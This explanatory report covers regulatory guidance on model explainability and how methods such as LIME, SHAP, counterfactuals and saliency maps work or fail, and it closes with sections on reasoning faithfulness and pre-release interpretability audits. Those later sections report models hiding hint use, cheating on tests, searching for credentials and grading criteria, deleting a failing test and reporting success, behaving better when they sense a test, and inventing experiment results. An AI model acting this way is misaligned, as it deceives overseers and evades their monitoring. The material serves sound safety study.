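On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The detailed text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions interpretability once, in describing how validators assess whether a model's design is sound. They may examine the theory behind it, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more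 practical. A bank could therefore compare a model with others instead of explaining it.

These explanations are for validators, who are in a similar position to the developer or auditor in the earlier examples. The Federal Reserve does not ask banks to show explanations to the staff who act on individual outputs. It warns, however, that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding its limitations and adding other analysis and information. It also expects "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. These experts challenge the model as a whole, and nobody is specifically assigned to notice when an individual refusal rests on a blank income field.

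The guidance also considers only a narrow range of harms. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are financial loss, errors in financial reporting and flawed financial or risk management decisions. Under this definition, wrongly refusing someone credit matters mainly for what it costs the bank. Applicants who are refused must rely on a separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles them to a statement of specific reasons.

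Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so it does not cover a language model that writes a rationale for each lending decision. The Federal Reserve leaves such systems to each bank's general risk management. The regulators plan to ask the public for information on both kinds of AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA.

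In supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity. For newer techniques, a bank may count poor interpretability or explainability towards a model's complexity. A model that staff struggle to explain can therefore end up in a higher tier, with more demanding validation and monitoring. This gives the bank a way to manage an opaque model besides attaching an explanation to it.

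Singapore has gone furthest in writing AI-specific rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). This includes generative AI and AI agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on life cycle controls start in October 2028. Tan also reported that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance.

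Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarises the November 2025 draft, which included explainability among its life-cycle controls. If MAS kept that control, institutions have until October 2028 to meet it. Under the draft, an institution decides how much explainability a system needs according to the risk it poses, taking into account how far the final decision relies on AI and how much the outcome affects customers. The institution assesses risk before and after it applies controls, so it has to estimate residual risk separately.

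A bank might record low reliance on AI because a loan officer makes every final decision. But if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation, as with the credit scores in the SCHUFA case, the bank has chosen its level of explainability based on a misleading record. The acceptance rate in the bank's logs would be a better starting point for measuring reliance than the officer's formal role, though a high rate could also mean that the model is usually right.

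### Data protection: opacity as a risk in itself

The EDPS guidance is for EU institutions that develop, buy or use AI systems to process personal data. It calls interpretability and explainability a *sine qua non*, because an institution that does not understand its own system cannot make sure it meets its data protection duties. The institution needs this understanding to find errors and biases, notice misuse and make the system auditable.

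The first risk the EDPS describes is therefore an "uninterpretable or unexplainable AI system", which it treats separately from the risk of inaccurate output. The EDPS defines the event to avoid as a breach of data protection law, and an institution that makes a correct decision about someone but cannot account for it may still have breached its duties. The formula for expected harm given earlier does not capture this risk, because under it an opaque model that was never wrong would cause no harm.

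The EDPS suggests starting with documentation that covers the type of model and why the developer chose it, the source of the training data, accuracy for different groups, possible biases, and what the system cannot do. The institution can also analyse the outputs statistically. Finally, it should consider techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

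The EDPS is more optimistic about those techniques than the bank specialists. Its X-ray example presents a heatmap generated by LIME as helping radiologists understand the model's reasoning. Two months earlier, *Managing explanations* had warned that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. If the heatmap is wrong about the model, the institution has formally addressed opacity, but its staff hold a false belief about how the system works. Documented error rates for different groups avoid that danger because anyone with the test data can check them.

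The EDPS lists five risks to fairness, with interpretation bias separate from the biases that come from the training data and the algorithm. It notes that people who review a system's results may accept or reject some of them because of their own conscious or unconscious biases. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from one district, for example, might treat "short credit history" as decisive for them and minor for everyone else. Even if the explanations she sees are faithful to the model, more of them would only give her more material to read selectively. The lender would need to compare her decisions across districts to find the problem.

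### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, privacy and fairness. NIST uses the two words differently from the EDPS. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. By these definitions, a table of default rates is enough to make a credit score interpretable but not to make the model explainable.

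NIST suggests managing the risk from poor explainability by describing how the system works in a way that suits the reader's role, knowledge and skill. It acknowledges that an organisation may have to trade interpretability against accuracy or privacy, but it leaves that choice to the organisation and does not set a level of acceptable risk. It asks organisations to document the negative risks that remain for the system's acquirers and end users. A provider that knows overseers often accept its system's mistakes could record that here, much as it could under the AI Act's rules on foreseeable misuse.

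NIST says more about overreliance in the generative AI profile it added in July 2024. One of the profile's twelve risks is "human-AI configuration", which includes automation bias, overreliance and unjustified aversion to algorithms. NIST also recognises that an explanation can itself cause overreliance. Under another risk, confabulation, it warns that a model may invent reasoning or citations that appear to support its answer, and that these can mislead people into trusting the answer.

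The profile nevertheless recommends that developers use explanation techniques, such as counterfactual prompting, and document the results. In counterfactual prompting, a developer changes part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. This advice is compatible with the warning. A developer who changes an applicant's postcode and sees the recommendation flip has learned something about the model's behaviour, but if the model writes that it based its recommendation on the applicant's debts, that explanation must be checked like any other output.

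The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Those changes would not affect the framework's advice on explanations.

### Who asks for evidence that the explanation works?

The FDA gives detailed recommendations on disclosures but says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. Software could do well in such a test even if its users rely on it too much. Suppose 18 of 20 specialists can find and correctly describe the guideline behind a kidney treatment recommendation. They might still accept most recommendations that cite the right guideline but rest on an outdated laboratory result. To find that out, the developer would have to include wrong recommendations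 in the test and count how many the specialists accept.

A device manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 and lists an explanation among its risk controls must verify that the control is effective. Device law places no such duty on a developer whose software is exempt from device regulation partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, even though that software depends more on their review.

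US bank regulators want evidence about models, and the Federal Reserve describes one way to get it, "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. A bank could apply the same method to its officers' final decisions to see whether officers who have explanations make better decisions than the model. It would learn little about wrongful refusals this way, because it never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

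Under the other frameworks, organisations are expected to check whether their controls work, and these controls include explanations. Under the Singapore draft, institutions would regularly review their controls on human oversight, according to Baker McKenzie. The EDPS expects an institution to assess whether a measure has reduced the risk enough and to add others if it has not. NIST asks organisations to assess the effectiveness of their controls regularly, and its generative AI profile recommends involving end users and operators in testing. But the EDPS and NIST let each organisation decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital could therefore record its heatmaps as effective because radiologists say they are helpful, even if the radiologists accept as many wrong diagnoses as before.

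## How do explanation methods work, and when do they misdescribe the model?

Radiologists cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it highlights the parts of the X-ray that affected the model's diagnosis, but engineers can often find out by testing the heatmap against the model. These tests measure the heatmap's faithfulness.

A small invented model makes the main methods easier to compare. A lender's model gives every applicant a refusal score that starts at 0.2. It adds 0.3 if monthly income is below €2,000, 0.1 if debts exceed €10,000, and another 0.2 if both are true. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.6 or more. One applicant, who earns €1,800 a month and has debts of €12,000, scores 0.8, so the lender refuses her.

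### Models simple enough to read

Like the property-price model described earlier, this one needs no separate explanation. Somewhat larger models can also be readable, such as scorecards, which add up points, and short decision trees, which sort cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretable models as providing their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute.

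People can still misread a model's weights. Income and rent tend to rise together, so training a model to predict repayment may put most of the weight on rent and very little on income. A reader who sees the small weight would be right that the model barely uses income, but wrong to conclude that income hardly affects repayment.

A scorecard can also contain an opaque model. If one line adds 0.3 for a poor rating from a credit agency, the loan officer can follow the addition but doesn't know how the agency arrived at the rating. Each step in a decision tree with 500 branches is clear, but the whole tree is too large for anyone to keep in mind. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the reader, so a model that its developers understand may be opaque to the loan officers who use it.

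### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Many models are too complex to read, so developers use post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside. LIME, published in 2016, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, perhaps a thousand.
2. It runs the complex model on each copy and records the score.
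3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

LIME fits a linear model, which gives each input one fixed effect, but in the lender's model the effect of debt depends on income. High debts add 0.1 to the score if income is high and 0.3 if it is low. The effects LIME reports therefore depend on its settings. If equally weighted copies are spread evenly across the four combinations of high and low income and debt, LIME gives income 0.4 and debt 0.2. If the weights fall steeply with distance from the applicant's record, the values approach 0.5 and 0.3. If the copies differ so little from the original that no income reaches €2,000 and no debt falls to €10,000, every copy scores 0.8 and LIME gives both inputs zero.

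Each of these results correctly describes a different neighbourhood, but an overseer sees only the numbers and cannot tell which neighbourhood the developer chose. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same applicant can rank the inputs differently.

### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP, published in 2017, applies a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more together than they would alone. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the model's score is the winnings. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when each input is added.

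Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the contribution of an input j:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

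A model can't usually run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps. The simplest way is to borrow values from a reference applicant, in this case someone with a good income and low debts. The four scores are then:

| What the model knows about the applicant | Refusal score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither income nor debt | 0.2 |
| Income only | 0.5 |
| Debt only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

With two inputs there are two orders, so each difference has a weight of one half:

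income = ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4

debt = ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2

The contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Popoola and Sheppard call this property efficiency and list three others. Two inputs that always make the same difference get equal contributions, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and if a model is the sum of two others, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two. Only Shapley's formula satisfies all four, which helps explain why SHAP is so popular. But these are rules for dividing up a score, which is usually not what the people who receive the result want to know about.

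An overseer wants to know whether the refusal was right, but the contributions don't show this. Suppose the applicant earns €2,800 and somebody typed €1,800. The contributions are still 0.4 and 0.2, and they accurately describe how the model reached a mistaken refusal. They would also be the same if the €2,000 limit were a poor predictor of who repays.

The applicant wants to know what would change the decision, and the SHAP contributions don't show her that. She needs €200 more a month. Another applicant, with the same debts and an income of €900, needs €1,100 more but gets the same contributions, 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt. The contributions also don't show that half of the debt figure comes from the extra 0.2 for having both problems, which SHAP splits equally between the two inputs.

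The choice of reference can change which input appears to be the main reason for the score. Suppose the developer picks a reference applicant with low debts and a low income. The score is now 0.5 with neither input known, 0.5 with income alone, 0.8 with debt alone and 0.8 with both. Income, previously the main reason, now contributes 0 and debt contributes 0.3, although the applicant and the model are the same as before. SHAP software usually averages over a group of real people instead of using a single reference, so the result depends on who is in the group.

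Exact calculation also becomes expensive. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to consider, so the software normally approximates.

### Proofs and attacks

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general limit on methods whose contributions add up to the full change in the score and also add up across models, as SHAP's do. For flexible models such as most neural networks, people who see only these contributions may do no better than guessing at simple questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. SHAP may still help answer such questions for some models, but this isn't guaranteed. Developers can usually answer the question more directly by raising the income slightly and running the model again.

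*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that can hide a model's discrimination from both explanation methods. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which often look odd, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A dishonest provider can train a second model to recognise these records, so that the system discriminates only when a record looks real. Since LIME and SHAP base their explanations mostly on the system's responses to artificial records, they can attribute a discriminatory decision to some harmless input.

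An auditor can avoid this trap by examining decisions about real applicants. Comparing refusal rates between districts needs no artificial records at all.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. Whether an applicant would have received the same reasons if she belonged to another ethnic group is a causal question. Answering it requires assumptions about how ethnicity affects the rest of her record, such as her postcode and job history, and the data alone cannot confirm those assumptions. This is a good argument against accepting explanations as proof of fairness, but a weaker one against using them to look for unfairness, as the auditor did in the earlier postcode example.

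### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, the developer specifies which inputs may change and how to measure the size of a change. A program such as DiCE then searches for small changes that move the score past the cut-off, and may return several different ones. The refused applicant would have crossed the cut-off with either €200 more monthly income (a score of 0.3) or €2,000 less debt (a score of 0.5).

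Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered record, so counterfactuals are much easier to verify than SHAP values. They also answer the applicant's question, and the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that this kind of information could be sufficient under the GDPR.

A true counterfactual can still mislead by omission. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant will not learn that paying off some debt would also have worked. If the model had also penalised her postcode, the statement about €200 could still have been true, even though a different postcode would also have changed the decision. A provider could hide the postcode's role by telling the program not to vary it.

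It isn't obvious which change is smallest, either. An extra €200 a month is 11% of her income, and €2,000 is 17% of her debts, but she may find it easier to repay €2,000 once than to get a permanent raise. The program also tends to assume that inputs can change independently. If she gets the extra €200 by changing employers, a model that counts years in the current job may reject her again.

The searches often start from random points, so repeated runs can suggest different changes. If the lender retrains the model before she reapplies, the advice may no longer be correct.

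### Heatmaps and disagreements between methods

Developers can also look inside a neural network and compute its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. For an image, the result is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared its saliency maps before and after. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that describes the network should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct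 labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because they produced almost the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Randomising the weights quickly scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, so someone looking at the map could easily have believed it.

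Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A heatmap that traces the ribs and the edge of the heart might therefore look sensible to a radiologist even if the network had learned nothing about pneumonia. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network and still describe it badly.

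Developers who try several methods on the same output often get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. When two methods rank different inputs as the most important, a developer has little evidence about which to trust.

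*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less, and it lets developers control how much they disagree. This would help a lender avoid showing an officer one reason and an auditor another. But two methods can agree and both be wrong. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls agreement a circular test because it rewards methods for matching each other.

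### A benchmark with known answers

Katakam, of the credit company Credit Karma, avoided the circularity by generating data from known formulas. Each of the three tasks had 20 inputs, but only five or six affected the correct answer. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and measured how much weight the explanation methods put on the irrelevant inputs. One of the methods was Katakam's own, which filters the gradient to suppress noise.

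| Task | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each input has a fixed effect | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| A few inputs have curved effects | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Inputs act in combination | 50% | 63% | 40% |

A method that spread its weight evenly over all 20 inputs would put 70% to 75% on the irrelevant ones. LIME was not much better on the two harder tasks. It did well on the easiest task, as expected of a method that fits a linear model.

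Some of this apparent error may come from the network rather than the explanation method. Katakam derived the correct attributions from the formula behind the data, but a network can also learn accidental patterns in irrelevant inputs. On the harder tasks, the networks got every training example right but only about 85% of new ones, so they had probably memorised some noise. If a network did use an irrelevant input, an explanation that gives that input weight is faithful to the network.

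Katakam also scored the methods only on cases that the network got right. This is reasonable because a network may use different inputs when it goes wrong, and the formula then no longer provides the correct answer. But overseers most need help with wrong outputs, and the benchmark did not test explanations of those. The networks' confidence would have given little warning of errors, since it averaged about 99% on right answers and 94% on wrong ones.

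On real data the differences almost disappeared. Katakam replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with their average values, retrained the network, and measured how much accuracy fell. LIME identified the important inputs slightly better than the others on records of 30,000 credit card customers, and Katakam's own method came last on a dataset about income, but both gaps were tiny. Because the test averages the explanations over all customers, it is relevant to an auditor looking for general patterns but shows little about whether any single customer's explanation was right.

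### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Some write the explanation after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning first. They generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the written reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also leave out something that influenced the answer more.

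Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and a researcher can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, acknowledged using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

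In a loan file, the equivalent might be a note from the branch manager saying "I'd turn this one down". A model could follow the note but explain the refusal with three sensible sentences about the applicant's debts. Those sentences might justify the refusal, and an overseer who checked them against the file would find nothing wrong, but would not learn that the model had followed the note.

Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. Naru News also describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which an AI monitor tried to catch another model that cheated on a task by quitting the tests early so that it appeared to pass. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Finding a shortcut in the reasoning is much stronger evidence that the model took it than finding none is that it didn't.

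Training can weaken the evidence further. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%.

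If those signs track actual shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. That supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often, although one small run and one comparison cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

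The same thing could plausibly happen with a model that writes rationales for loan decisions. If reviewers give a lower score to every rationale that mentions an applicant's postcode, training might teach the model to ignore postcodes, or only to stop mentioning them. The rationales would look the same either way. Counterfactual prompting with different postcodes could show which had happened.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other model available in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. If a lender switches to a new language model, faithfulness results for the old one may therefore not apply to the new one.

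Developers can try to train in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that they rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about the output that follows. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. All three improved. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded in this way.

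However, a reader who can predict a model's answer from its reasoning may still not know what caused the answer. Someone who reads "Her debts exceed the limit, so refuse" can easily predict a refusal, even if the real reason was her postcode. Other researchers look for such causes in the model's internal activity instead of its text.

### Matching methods to the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to match explanation methods to the parts of the Act they suit. They rated the ten methods that appeared most often in 30 recent surveys, including LIME, SHAP and DiCE, from 1 to 5 on seven properties. These included whether a method's explanations name only inputs that mattered, whether they are similar for similar cases, and whether they are short. A legal expert on the team decided which properties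 each group of articles requires, and a formula combined the ratings and requirements into a score between 0 and 1.

Sovrano and colleagues require faithfulness, stability and brevity for an affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86. SHAP scores highest for this article, at 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scores 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scores 0.67. SHAP also leads for Articles 13 and 14, which concern deployers and overseers, and for the technical documentation under Article 11. LIME rates no higher than 3 on any property and gets the lowest mark for stability and for resistance to manipulation. Its score for Article 86 works out at 0.40.

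Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to choosing a method, not as proof of compliance. The scores are weakly supported even as a guide, because they rest on ratings that are judgements from the literature. ChatGPT drafted these ratings, and the researchers then revised every one. They checked that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the ranking, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way.

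SHAP's score for Article 86 depends a good deal on its two faithfulness ratings. Sovrano and colleagues give exact SHAP values full marks for naming only inputs that contribute and for missing none, but warn that approximations can be less faithful. In Katakam's benchmark, an approximate version put 41% and 50% of its weight on irrelevant inputs in the two harder tasks. If both ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's score would drop to 0.67, slightly below Anchors and level with RuleSHAP.

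DiCE would be level with them too. It loses most of its points because repeated runs return different changes. A lender would be unwise to rule out counterfactuals because of this ranking, given what the Court of Justice said about them. It could fix the instability for a given applicant by saving the first result.

Sovrano and colleagues do not count brevity as a requirement for explanations given to overseers. They suggest that companies show simpler rules or decision trees on the screen and keep the SHAP analysis in the technical file. This is practical, but an overseer would then read a simplification of a model that SHAP itself only approximates, and each step can lose the detail that would have exposed an error. The company would need to test the on-screen version, because the overseer sees that one.

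### Should high-risk systems use only readable models?

Sovrano and colleagues left out models that people can read directly, although some researchers think these are the only acceptable choice for high-stakes decisions. Part of their argument, as Afroogh and colleagues put it, is that if a second model explained an opaque one with complete faithfulness, the opaque one would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. Every post-hoc explanation is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

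This argument is convincing against the idea that a simple model can fully stand in for a complex one, but it is weaker against explanations that make narrower claims. For example, "With €200 more income, the lender would have approved you" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it is true and the lender can verify it.

The practical argument seems stronger. With a readable model, the developer and the auditor need not worry about reference groups, random copies or a provider that games the explanation method. The lender can show an applicant the rules that actually decided her case, which is close to what the Court of Justice demanded in CK's case. Whether a readable model also helps loan officers catch more errors is a separate question about human behavior.

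The usual objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that today's successful models often perform well because of internal representations that nobody can interpret. The invented lender's model shows one reason why. Its extra 0.2 applies only when an applicant has both a low income and high debts, and a scorecard that gives separate points for each input cannot express that. A developer can add one such rule by hand, but 20 inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a model that included them all would not be readable. A neural network can learn which combinations matter without anyone listing them.

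How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. It may lose almost none if each input's effect depends little on the other inputs. A lender can measure the loss by training a readable model and an opaque one on the same records and comparing their errors on the same new applicants. A gap of two percentage points, as in the earlier example, may justify the opaque model, but a gap of a tenth of a point is little reason to accept it and the doubts about its explanations.

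For chest X-rays, there may be no alternative to an opaque model, because nobody can write a short list of rules about individual pixels that detects pneumonia. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test such a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making claims about how it reaches its answers. A hospital could do this by comparing the model's diagnoses with later laboratory results, separately for each type of scanner and group of patients. The hospital would learn how often the model is wrong and for which patients, but not whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

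## Can inspecting a model's internals show that it is safe to release?

Tests show how a model behaves only in the situations somebody tried. A company about to release a general-purpose language model also wants to know how it will behave in other situations, because customers may build it into anything from a lending system to a hospital's records system. Developers and outside assessors therefore inspect the model's activations, the thousands of numbers a neural network computes at each step as it processes and generates text. An explanation of these activations has to support a judgement about the whole model.

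Inspection has uncovered specific problems and given reasons to trust some behavioural tests less. It can't yet show that a model is safe, mainly because nobody has a good estimate of how often the tools miss a fault.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small formula that estimates one property from a model's activations. Suppose a lender uses a language model to recommend loan decisions, and the model's developer wants to know whether the activations encode an applicant's ethnicity. The developer writes pairs of loan files that differ only in the applicant's name. In each pair, one of the names is common in an ethnic minority.

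Suppose also that there are only two activations. They average (3, 1) for the files with minority names and (1, 1) for the others. The difference, (2, 0), is the probe's direction. To score a file, the developer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The two averages score 6 and 2, so 4 is a natural cut-off. A new file with activations (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, which is above the cut-off, so the developer infers that it has a minority name.

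A high probe score suggests that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the property. For example, if the minority names were longer than the others, the probe could be measuring length.

Probes find only what a developer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into features without a list of properties to look for. It learns a large set of directions, d, and rewrites every activation pattern as a sum of a few of them:

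activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and favours solutions in which almost every f is zero, which is why they are called "sparse". Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so the name is an interpretation.

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The developer adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations while the model runs, and compares the outputs. If subtracting the ethnicity direction turned refusals into approvals, that would be good evidence that the model had been using ethnicity or something closely tied to it.

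The effect of steering can be hard to predict from a feature's name. Anthropic studied a case in which an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then tried ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderately strengthening such a feature produced more misbehaviour, while strengthening it a lot produced refusals. A developer who suppressed every feature with an alarming name could therefore remove some of the model's caution.

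### What Anthropic inspected in Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Its system card, the technical report published with a model, describes two main uses of tools for inspecting the model's internals.

Anthropic looked for bad habits that the model might be learning in training. It chose features linked to concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged sampled transcripts in which one of these features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. An AI system grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups. In one group, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

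Anthropic also examined individual incidents, including one in which the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model's written reasoning contained no mention of grading. But Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions included references to a grader at about a tenth of the positions in the text, such as "grading will check this".

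In the same transcript, the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible, but assessors who had only the autoencoder would have found no sign of this awareness.

The verbaliser can invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as solidly established if the verbaliser mentions it consistently, especially at several positions. Consistency is reasonable protection against random errors, but a verbaliser with a general tendency to report tests would also mention them consistently.

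The verbaliser's other main use was to detect test awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in its automated behavioural audits, which are simulated conversations where another AI system tries to provoke misconduct. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing, it found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company, the rate was roughly 0.3%. This comparison makes it less likely that the verbaliser reports test awareness regardless of context, although Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in real high-stakes situations than in routine coding.

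Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness from pairs of prompts in which one prompt said that the situation was a test. The probe's results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. A probe built this way might respond more to talk about tests than to a model's unstated recognition that it is being tested.

To find out whether awareness mattered, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from three related directions and repeated the audits. It used unrelated directions as a control, because any steering might change behaviour. Misconduct rose moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript's deception score exceeded 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The audits had therefore made the model look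 somewhat better than it was, though on this evidence not dramatically.

### How much weight did the release decision put on this?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the risk of harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. The assessment considers how likely the model is to attempt serious harm and how likely monitoring and security are to stop it. Evidence on the first question includes behavioural audits, trial use inside the company, checks of the training data and experience with earlier models. Anthropic says the "limited amount" of work on those earlier models' internals gave it further reassurance.

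So the internal evidence was one of several supports for the decision. This weight seems right, because Anthropic did much of the work on early versions of the model and warns that the final version may behave differently.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a more formal argument with eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The alignment assessment, which includes inspecting the model's internals, is one of four grounds for that claim. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. If so, that would weaken the assessment more than it would weaken, for example, the security measures.

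### Later models and the problem of test awareness

Anthropic looked for places where Claude Mythos 5.1's internal activity differed from its words. The model's *System Card* describes an AI investigator equipped with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that puts activations into words. In one conversation, the model wrote that a new strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running the game. The tool described the model at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

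This helps developers because the invented test result looks like a real one in the model's output. Anthropic also found cases where the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important, or treated a user as having approved an action when the user had not. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

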